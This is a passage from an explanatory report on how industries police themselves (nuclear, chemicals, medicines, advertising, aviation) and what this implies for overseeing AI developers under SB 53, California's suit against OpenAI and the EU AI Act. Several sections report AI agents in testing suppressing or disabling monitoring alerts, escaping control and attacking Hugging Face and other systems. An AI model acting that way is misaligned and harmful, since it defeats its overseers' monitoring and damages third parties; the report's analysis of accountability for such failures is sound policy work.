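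The NRC is also planning fewer inspections, partly because its chairman, Ho Nieh, considers the industry's own safety culture extremely robust. He called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". They were arguably more intrusive at Peach Bottom too, where INPO identified many of the problems but could not make the company fix them.

### Self-assessment in chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry's reputation, already poor, became worse, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

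According to King and Lenox, the programme could do little about a member that ignored it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often restricts how far rivals can penalise each other.

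#### Did members pollute less?

Some scholars thought the programme could work anyway, through embarrassment, new norms and the exchange of good ideas. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and do nothing. King and Lenox tested these predictions with government data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others in the same line of business:

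relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and type

A positive figure means the facility was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the figures for each company's facilities, giving larger facilities more weight, and found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. They also found that companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known or dirtier than others in their sector.

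The last result makes the comparison harder to interpret. If companies joined because they found it difficult to cut pollution, members would improve slowly even if the programme helped them. If they joined because they were about to cut pollution anyway, the programme would appear more effective than it was.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the pollution being measured. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. That pressure should not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so a difference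 between the Louisiana plant and a similar non-member's plant is more likely to come from the programme. The method fails if Dow transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other, though the researchers' statistical tests did not detect such a problem.

In the published study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. That is a large difference, given that pollution across the whole sample fell by only about 4% a year. But the earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The estimate therefore depends on the sample and the method. The programme probably did not substantially reduce pollution in these years, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

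Membership could make pollution worse by protecting companies from criticism. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders who see that two companies belong to the same programme may not notice that one is much dirtier. Barnett and King found evidence that Responsible Care did protect the industry. They studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how each affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. The harm to these companies increased after Bhopal and decreased after Responsible Care began. Fading memories of Bhopal may also explain the decrease, although they found signs that an accident at a member did less harm to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member.

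#### Did members have fewer accidents?

The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but they are too far apart to establish by how much.

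Companies have a stronger self-interest in preventing accidents than in cutting routine emissions. Barnett and King found that shares in the company responsible for an accident fell by about 1% more than expected over the next five days. An accident can also hurt the company's rivals, which gives them a reason to help prevent one. Routine pollution mainly harms people who live nearby, and studies of American polluters found little sign that they lost business over it. Voluntary programmes may therefore work best for dangers that companies already want to avoid.

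The American Chemistry Council now claims that its members' employee safety record is more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing. The members report their own figures, and the comparison does not adjust for differences between companies that join and those that don't.

#### Outside certification

Companies in Responsible Care at first assessed their own performance, which was an obvious weakness. From 2005 the association required outside certification, which allowed researchers to compare members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and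 Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

These studies suggest that checking is not enough if the standard is weak or failing the check has few consequences, though they cannot rule out a small benefit. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company has a programme for reducing waste even if its emissions stay the same. Similarly, an AI developer that commissions an audit against a vague framework could pass without changing its behaviour.

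### Public rulings in medicines

British drug companies that belong to the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) must follow its code on promoting prescription medicines. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority runs the complaints procedure independently of the association, as Clifford Chance's *ABPI trade association member suspended for two years* (2023) explains. When someone complains, the authority asks the company to respond, then rules on whether it broke the code. Either side can take the ruling to an appeal board. A company that loses must promise to stop the conduct.

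For more serious breaches, the appeal board can publicly reprimand the company, order an audit of its procedures, or report it to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it. Separately, a government agency enforces the law on advertising medicines.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, went through most of these steps after sponsoring courses that taught health professionals how to set up a weight-loss service. The authority investigated from June 2021 to November 2022, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group after ‘sustained improvements’* (2025) reports that the appeal board concluded the courses, offered through LinkedIn, were part of a large promotional campaign for Saxenda that the company had "knowingly paid for and which was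 disguised".

The appeal board reported the company to the ABPI's board, which ordered an audit and then, in March 2023, suspended the company for two years. The ABPI said this was the eighth such sanction in 40 years. The low number could mean that companies rarely commit serious breaches, or that they are reluctant to punish a fellow member.

Novo Nordisk could still sell its medicines, but it lost its place in the ABPI's groups, including the board, and its access to the association's briefings. It remained subject to the code and the authority's rulings. This avoids a common problem with expulsion, which is that the association may lose its influence over the company.

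The suspension came with further audits, which showed that change was slow. In April 2024, a year into the suspension, the ABPI's board acknowledged progress but had serious concerns about the company's culture and how quickly it was acting, according to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*. The board also questioned whether the company's global management had taken the case seriously enough. It restored the company's membership in March 2025, after later audits satisfied it that the improvements were clear and sustained. In the ABPI's announcement (2025), Novo Nordisk said it had taken the suspension extremely seriously "from day one", which is hard to reconcile with the doubts the board had expressed 11 months earlier.

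The sequence is fairly good evidence that the scheme changed the company's procedures. The ABPI told the company what it wanted, sent auditors back to check, and kept the company out until it was satisfied. The sequence doesn't show whether the company now breaks the code less often. Pink Sheet's *UK ABPI Suspends Novo Nordisk Over Code Breach* links to another report that the authority found the company in breach again, over its work with pharmacists, but didn't impose the heaviest censure.

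### Could AI developers police each other?

These cases suggest that peers can enforce a standard if one firm's accident would hurt the others, if they can exclude a firm from something it needs, and if a regulator can step in when the firm resists. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

#### Shared exposure

An accident at one AI developer can affect the others. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, soon led to demands for details from OpenAI's rivals and to a bill in Congress. This happens in other industries too. Barnett and King cite research finding that one drug company's recall reduced the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%.

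But AI developers also compete for customers, whereas most American utilities in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area. Suppose an accident at one developer would lead to rules that cost a rival $300 million, but would also bring the rival $100 million in profit from customers who switched, for a net loss of $200 million. If pressing the first developer to fix a fault would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 3%, it would be worth up to $4 million to the rival. If the new customers would bring $400 million in profit instead, the rival would gain from the accident and have no financial reason to prevent it.

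AI developers could also all face strict rules after a serious accident at a company they have little influence over, such as a start-up or foreign developer that never joined an industry association. INPO now faces this problem with new reactor companies, after decades in which it could count on every operator being a member.

#### The power to exclude

The Frontier Model Forum, a safety association whose members include several of the largest AI developers, is the most obvious candidate for INPO's role. It is unclear whether the Forum could suspend or expel a member for breaking a safety promise. It would also need a way to establish that a breach had happened, and developers are unlikely to let a direct rival's engineers read their training logs. An independent evaluator could inspect the developers and report to the chief executives of all the members, much as INPO does. The evaluators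 at Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of the necessary access, though under separate agreements with each company.

The threat of expulsion would deter a developer only if expulsion harmed it. An expelled drug company can go on selling medicines, and an expelled AI developer could presumably go on selling models. The threat would be much stronger if insurers or government purchasers required membership. If members agreed not to deal with an expelled rival, they could breach the competition law that limited Responsible Care. A small association would also find it awkward to expel one of its largest members, because its standards would matter less without that member.

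#### A regulator that can act

The NRC could keep Peach Bottom closed until it was satisfied with the company's plans. California's SB 53 allows only small fines and gives the state no comparable power to keep a model off the market. A developer that resisted its peers would therefore have much less to fear if those peers took the case to the state.

A regulator also has to keep its own inspectors. If AI developers set up a convincing scheme of their own, governments may be tempted to rely on it, as the NRC is now doing with INPO. An AI regulator that had never built its own expertise would be less able than the NRC to notice when the scheme was failing.

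## When a finding leads to legal action

Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO for more than two years, but it could not reopen Peach Bottom without satisfying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that persuasion works better when refusal leads to harsher measures. Their theory helps explain when a finding that carries no penalty can still change a firm's behaviour, and what backing an evaluator or watchdog needs.

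### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm to fix the problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes. The last two steps are suspending the firm's licence and revoking it. The base is widest because most cases should end there. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator should move back down the pyramid.

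A regulator that starts gently and escalates after a refusal can deal with both cooperative and uncooperative firms without knowing in advance which it faces. Punishing first requires heavy spending on litigation and antagonises firms that would have fixed the problem if asked, while persuasion alone fails with managers who realise they can ignore it. The regulator also needs intermediate sanctions, because if its only sanction is closure, firms know that it will hardly ever close a large employer over a small lapse.

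Suppose an evaluator asks a developer to fix a lapse, and the fix would cost $2 million. The developer sees a 60% chance that the evaluator will report a refusal to a regulator and a 50% chance that the regulator will then act, so the chance of legal action is 30%. A regulator that acts will fine the developer $10 million and make it fix the lapse anyway. Refusing costs 0.3 × ($10 million + $2 million), or $3.6 million on average, so the developer would save money by agreeing at once.

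If the fine is only $1 million, the expected cost of refusing is 0.3 × $3 million, or $0.9 million, so the developer refuses. It would agree only if it thought the chance of legal action was more than two-thirds. The evaluator's request and evidence are the same in both cases.

Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind a regulator that controls every level of the pyramid, but an AI evaluator controls only the base. The evaluator may hesitate to report a developer whose permission it needs for the next assessment, and the regulator that receives a report has its own priorities and may want stronger evidence. A developer that doubts the evaluator will report it, or that the regulator will act, has less reason to listen to the evaluator.

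### Referrals in American advertising

Since 1971, the American advertising industry has run a scheme that can refer cases to a regulator. The National Advertising Division (NAD), now part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, judges whether companies can support the claims in their national advertising. Most cases begin with a complaint from a competitor. For example, a mobile network might complain that a rival has exaggerated its own coverage.

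The rival sends NAD its evidence, both sides argue their case, and NAD decides. If the evidence for the claim is too weak, NAD recommends that the advertiser change or drop it. The advertiser then states whether it will comply, and NAD publishes the answer with its decision. An advertiser that disagrees can appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board.

NAD cannot fine anyone. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the decision, NAD can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on deceptive advertising, and announce the referral. The FTC may investigate, sue or decide that the case is not worth pursuing. Some advertisers go back to NAD once the FTC's staff contact them.

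BBB National Programs has long reported that more than 90% of advertisers comply. That is a high rate for a body with no powers, but the organisation is reporting on its own scheme. The figure also reflects what advertisers agree to do, and NAD generally looks at a case again only if someone complains that the advertiser hasn't done it.

An advertiser can comply with every decision and still keep making doubtful claims. In 2025 AT&T ran advertisements saying that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years. AT&T competes with T-Mobile, so it was not a neutral source, and NAD objected to the advertisements because its rules forbid companies to use its decisions in advertising. But if the count is right, NAD's decisions corrected individual advertisements and did little to change how T-Mobile wrote later ones.

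The threat of referral is probably only one reason for the high compliance rate. An advertiser that loses today may want to bring a complaint next year, so it has an interest in keeping the scheme running. Complying also costs little if the campaign is nearly over. Delaying an AI model by two months costs far more than dropping a slogan, so AI developers would probably comply less often under the same threat.

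AI has no equivalent of NAD, a standing tribunal that hears both sides before anyone involves the government. Watchdogs publish an allegation, the developer denies it, and any further action depends on a public official who has no duty to respond. California at least has a law that such an official could apply.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is illegal. California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, adopts most of this idea but doesn't require a regulator to approve the rules.

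Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework and outside evaluators' role in them. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, as Fortune noted in February.

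Under California's SB 53, a court can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, so a watchdog that finds a breach can publish its evidence and send it to the Attorney General, but cannot sue the developer under SB 53.

Because nobody has to approve a framework, a developer can comply with the law by promising little. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer can also weaken its rules later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The change would not excuse an earlier breach, but it would make the same conduct lawful from then on. The law therefore gives cautious developers a reason to remove any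 specific promise they might fail to keep.

The duty to report incidents has a different gap. A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident", usually within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

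Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to California, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and signed SB 53 instead.

The duty to follow the framework is separate from the duty to report. A developer that promises continuous monitoring in its framework and doesn't provide it may break SB 53 even if nobody gets hurt and there is no incident to report. Outsiders would struggle to discover that breach, because the monitoring of an unreleased model happens inside the company. SB 53 is therefore easiest to enforce when outsiders can check whether a developer complied, as they can when it has to publish a report with a new model.

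### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project made an allegation of that easier kind. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine which safeguards the company had to apply.

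The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI then released three models without doing this: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of the three system cards had a section on any of the four dangers or mentioned the tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices fitted specific regulatory requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk.

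OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive on cyber offence, since the company did publish an assessment of that danger under another name. It is much weaker on loss of control, for which, according to The Midas Project, the older Preparedness Framework has no assessment that could fill the gap. OpenAI did not say in its published reply what tier any of the models would have received.

OpenAI might also argue that it had promised to assign the tiers but not to publish them. That would explain why the tiers are not in the system cards. But SB 53 separately requires a developer to summarise its assessments when it releases a model, so if OpenAI had assessed loss of control, readers should have been able to find at least a summary.

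The September allegation is stronger than the one the Midas Project made about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, which depended on the meaning of an ambiguous clause. This time the watchdog mainly had to show that something was missing, and anyone could check by searching the same system cards.

The possible fine is still small. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers does. OpenAI could avoid further fines by adding four ratings to its next system card. This would take little work, although a high rating for loss of control might oblige it to add expensive safeguards.

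The Attorney General did sue OpenAI two months later, but over its testing practices. The complaint's title page cites two other laws, not SB 53, so the suit is poor evidence that the September allegation had any effect. The state may have judged SB 53's fines too small to justify a separate case, or it may still be considering one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, had dealt with OpenAI's safety practices before. In October 2025, after a long investigation of OpenAI's restructuring plan, he announced that the company had made concessions that would ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

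After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding information and warning that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

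#### The claims

The state makes two claims, and no court has tested either. One is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

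#### OpenAI's promises as evidence

OpenAI's own safety promises are central to the claim that it misled people. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs for weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of these policies as the Preparedness Framework's requirement for continuous, robust monitoring.

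This argument does not depend on SB 53. A company may mislead its customers if it publicly describes safeguards that don't match its practice. A voluntary promise can therefore have legal consequences if the company advertised it and someone can show that the company broke it. An evaluator who reports a breach is often trying to show that the company broke such a promise.

#### Where the evidence came from

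Much of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise, and quotes a warning from current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

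Outside investigators also contributed, though how much is less clear. Bonta writes that "OpenAI and third parties" identified further attacks after the break-in, but doesn't name the third parties there. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood reported the same numbers in August, but OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, so the state could have taken the numbers from either report.

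NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Still, an official with a subpoena learned something that evaluators had not, which is a considerable advantage of escalating to legal action.

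Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoena with mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reports that he also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

The California Attorney General's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General. An employee who cannot speak privately to Apollo under OpenAI's terms might therefore be able to speak privately to the state.

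Evaluators and other researchers probably made the case easier to build, by establishing details of the attack and finding other incidents that OpenAI had not reported. Their findings probably did not cause the suit, because the break-in was a major public event, OpenAI had disclosed it in July, and Bonta had his own power to investigate.

#### What the state wants

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In a California case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh, the trial judge counted misleading communications separately, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. OpenAI has made many public statements about safety, so the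 total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the number of incidents.

The court orders the state is seeking could cost OpenAI more. They would require it to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and it might also have to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A court can punish the company for ignoring an order to adopt specific safeguards, whereas a developer could decide that a breach is worth SB 53's fines.

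OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards since the break-in and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. He also pointed out that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. OpenAI is citing its openness in its defence, although the state is using the company's disclosures against it.

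Other developers' agents have also broken into systems, but that would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own precautions. The comparison may be a better argument against the nuisance claim, because a judge might hesitate to call something the whole industry does a nuisance. No court had ruled on either claim in the days after the filing.

### Expert alerts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN panel, to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90, the panel may formally start escalation by sending the Office a "qualified alert". It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer.

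The panel has to give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer for breaking its duties or refusing to cooperate. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

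To issue an alert, the panel needs a reasonable suspicion of danger, but it does not have to find that the developer broke a promise. It could therefore act against a company that had followed a weak framework perfectly. It can also address the evaluators' problem of access by asking the Commission to request information that the panel needs and only the developer has.

The Commission may still decide to do nothing after an alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts, and it is unclear whether the panel has ever sent one. The possibility of an alert may lead developers to improve a model's safeguards, but outsiders could not easily tell whether that was the reason.

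### When findings become evidence

The more often findings lead to legal action, the more reason a developer has to prevent findings. A group of advocacy organisations has already used developers' candid statements about risk in a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe and cites a passage in Anthropic's filing for its share offering, which says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

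A developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to write fewer internal assessments, make vaguer promises and give evaluators less access. They might also prefer a report that describes a practice without concluding whether it broke the company's policy. A company's own statements are particularly risky because courts generally admit them as evidence against it. An evaluator's report is often harder to use because a court may exclude it unless the author testifies.

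Companies would still make some disclosures despite this advice, because the law requires them. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about the main risks, and SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model. The advice would mostly affect what companies do voluntarily, such as inviting in embedded evaluators or publishing an account of an incident that falls below SB 53's threshold. Much of what outsiders know about AI developers comes from these voluntary practices.

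But silence also carries legal risk. Bonta treats OpenAI's alleged lack of transparency as a reason to think its violations go further, so a company that hides an incident may look worse in court if the incident comes out. California law also protects some good responses, because a plaintiff generally cannot use safety measures that a company took after an accident to prove that it was negligent before. A developer therefore has less to fear from improving its monitoring after a finding than from publicly admitting that the old monitoring was poor.

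There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger. On 16 September, two months before California sued, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. If it discloses fewer incidents in 2027, it may have become more secretive or its agents may have become easier to control. The delay between each incident and its disclosure might be a better guide, because improved safeguards alone would not make a company slower to report the incidents that still occur. Until now, developers have often taken weeks or months to disclose incidents, and have sometimes done so only after independent researchers found them.

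#### The rule for air accidents

American aviation law offers one way to protect candour. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents to find their causes and has no power to punish anyone. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of the Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. The Board relies on airlines and manufacturers for technical help, and their engineers can speak more freely if courts cannot use its conclusions to decide who pays the victims.

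The protection covers the Board's report, which contains its conclusions about the probable cause. The Board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports separately, and a court may admit those. Victims can also hire their own experts and obtain documents from the airline. The rule applies only to suits for damages, so it does not stop a regulator from acting on what the Board found.

A similar rule for AI could keep an evaluator's conclusions out of damages suits while leaving training logs, internal messages and test results available to plaintiffs. It would not have prevented California's suit, in which the state seeks penalties, court orders and the return of profits instead of compensation for victims. Customers and investors could still read the evaluator's report and react to it.

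#### The case against protection

Airlines cooperate partly because the law protects them, but also because they must report accidents and the Board can compel them to provide evidence. An AI evaluator usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. If lawmakers gave AI developers the same protection without the duties, developers could still withhold whatever they wanted.

Victims might also lose their best evidence. After an air crash, plenty of experts outside the airline can interpret the wreckage. But an AI developer may hold nearly all the records of an incident, and only an evaluator with inside access may understand them. A plaintiff who receives ten million lines of logs but cannot use the evaluator's explanation may be unable to prove their case.

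Protection would do the most damage where developers behave well mainly to avoid legal penalties, which is probably the case when the danger is to people who are not their customers. If those people cannot sue successfully, a developer that skips a test may have little to lose.

A company could also abuse the rule by bringing in an evaluator after every serious incident, passing on the most damaging facts in interviews, and then claiming that the law protected everything the evaluator had learned. Protecting only the evaluator's conclusions would limit this. Lawmakers could limit it further by protecting only developers that reported the incident promptly, kept their records and gave the evaluator full access.

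SB 53 already contains a milder compromise. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests, so officials can learn about a failure without immediately giving the details to rivals or plaintiffs. The state can still act on what it learns, so the exemption does little to reassure a developer that fears the Attorney General more than its customers.

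## Expert inquiries and the follow-up of their recommendations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend safety changes but cannot order them, and courts cannot use its conclusions to award damages after an air crash. Yet it reports that recipients have dealt acceptably with 82% of the more than 15,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967. One reason is that it keeps asking what became of each recommendation, often for years. Expert inquiries into Microsoft and BP also reached very critical conclusions, but what happened afterwards depended much more on the companies.

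### How the NTSB follows up

The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named organisation, such as a regulator, manufacturer, airline or union, and asks it to do something specific. The recipient writes back to explain what it has done, what it plans to do, or why it disagrees. NTSB staff assess the reply and propose a grade, which the board's members approve. The grade and the letters go into a public database, where anyone can look up which organisations refused which recommendations. The Department of Transportation must by law reply within 90 days, but private companies have no such duty.

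In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the plane's tail, so part of the mechanism unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control. The NTSB sent three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they take the mechanism apart. It also rewrote the assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to put together. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026.

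These changes match the recommendations so closely that the NTSB very probably caused them. But the NTSB had also written to the American and Canadian regulators, which could have forced De Havilland Canada to act, so the company may have complied partly because it expected an order.

Following up on recommendations takes a lot of work. In the year to September 2025, NTSB staff analysed 121 replies, held 60 meetings about open recommendations, and followed up 138 times by email or phone with recipients who had not answered, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

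Even then, recipients are slow. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment* (Roggow, 2025) examined the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. Those the NTSB had closed took an average of 1,381 days, nearly four years. The table shows the status of all 187 on 31 January 2025.

| Grade | Recommendations |
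|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable action | 80 |
| Closed, unacceptable action | 29 |
| Closed because the NTSB reconsidered or the recipient no longer existed | 9 |
| Open, acceptable response so far | 55 |
| Open, unacceptable response | 14 |

Repeating a recommendation sometimes works. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require charter and air-taxi operators to adopt formal systems for managing safety, and repeated the recommendation seven times before the FAA issued the rule in 2024. Two related recommendations, on recording and monitoring flight data, were still open with unacceptable responses after five and six repetitions. The FAA acted much faster on an urgent recommendation, taking three days to restrict open-door passenger flights that used harnesses passengers could not quickly release. It could carry out that recommendation by simply prohibiting the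 flights.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The 82% figure, from the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, covers almost six decades, so it is a weak measure of how recipients behave now. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates that stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, which suggests that those figures were cumulative too. The NTSB issued 131 new recommendations in 2025. If it issued that many in each of the next five years and recipients refused them all, the overall rate would still be about 79%.

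More recent results are weaker. Roggow studied 187 recommendations and found that recipients had satisfied the NTSB on 43% of them after five to ten years, a share that should rise as more of them close. *Up in the Air*, by InvestigateTV and journalists at Indiana University, examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB either recorded unacceptable action or replaced the recommendation after another crash.

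A rate based only on closed cases can also make a recipient that delays look more responsive than it is. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. (The NTSB's website gives 67 and nine for the same year.) The car safety regulator had five acceptable closures and no unacceptable ones, but another 62 recommendations to it were open with an unacceptable response. The railway regulator also had five acceptable closures and no unacceptable ones, with 38 recommendations open with an unacceptable response. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's count that the railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

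The acceptance rate also counts every recommendation equally. Suppose an inquiry makes ten recommendations to a company. Eight are cheap and would each prevent one accident over the next decade. The other two are expensive and would each prevent 20. If the company carries out only the cheap ones, its acceptance rate is 80%, but it prevents only eight of 48 avoidable accidents, or 17%.

Some recommendations can be fulfilled just by publishing a document. After an anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt a voluntary safety system. The regulator published it in March 2025, which fulfilled the recommendation whether or not any operator changed its practice. Similarly, De Havilland Canada's new manual prevents a crash only if mechanics follow it.

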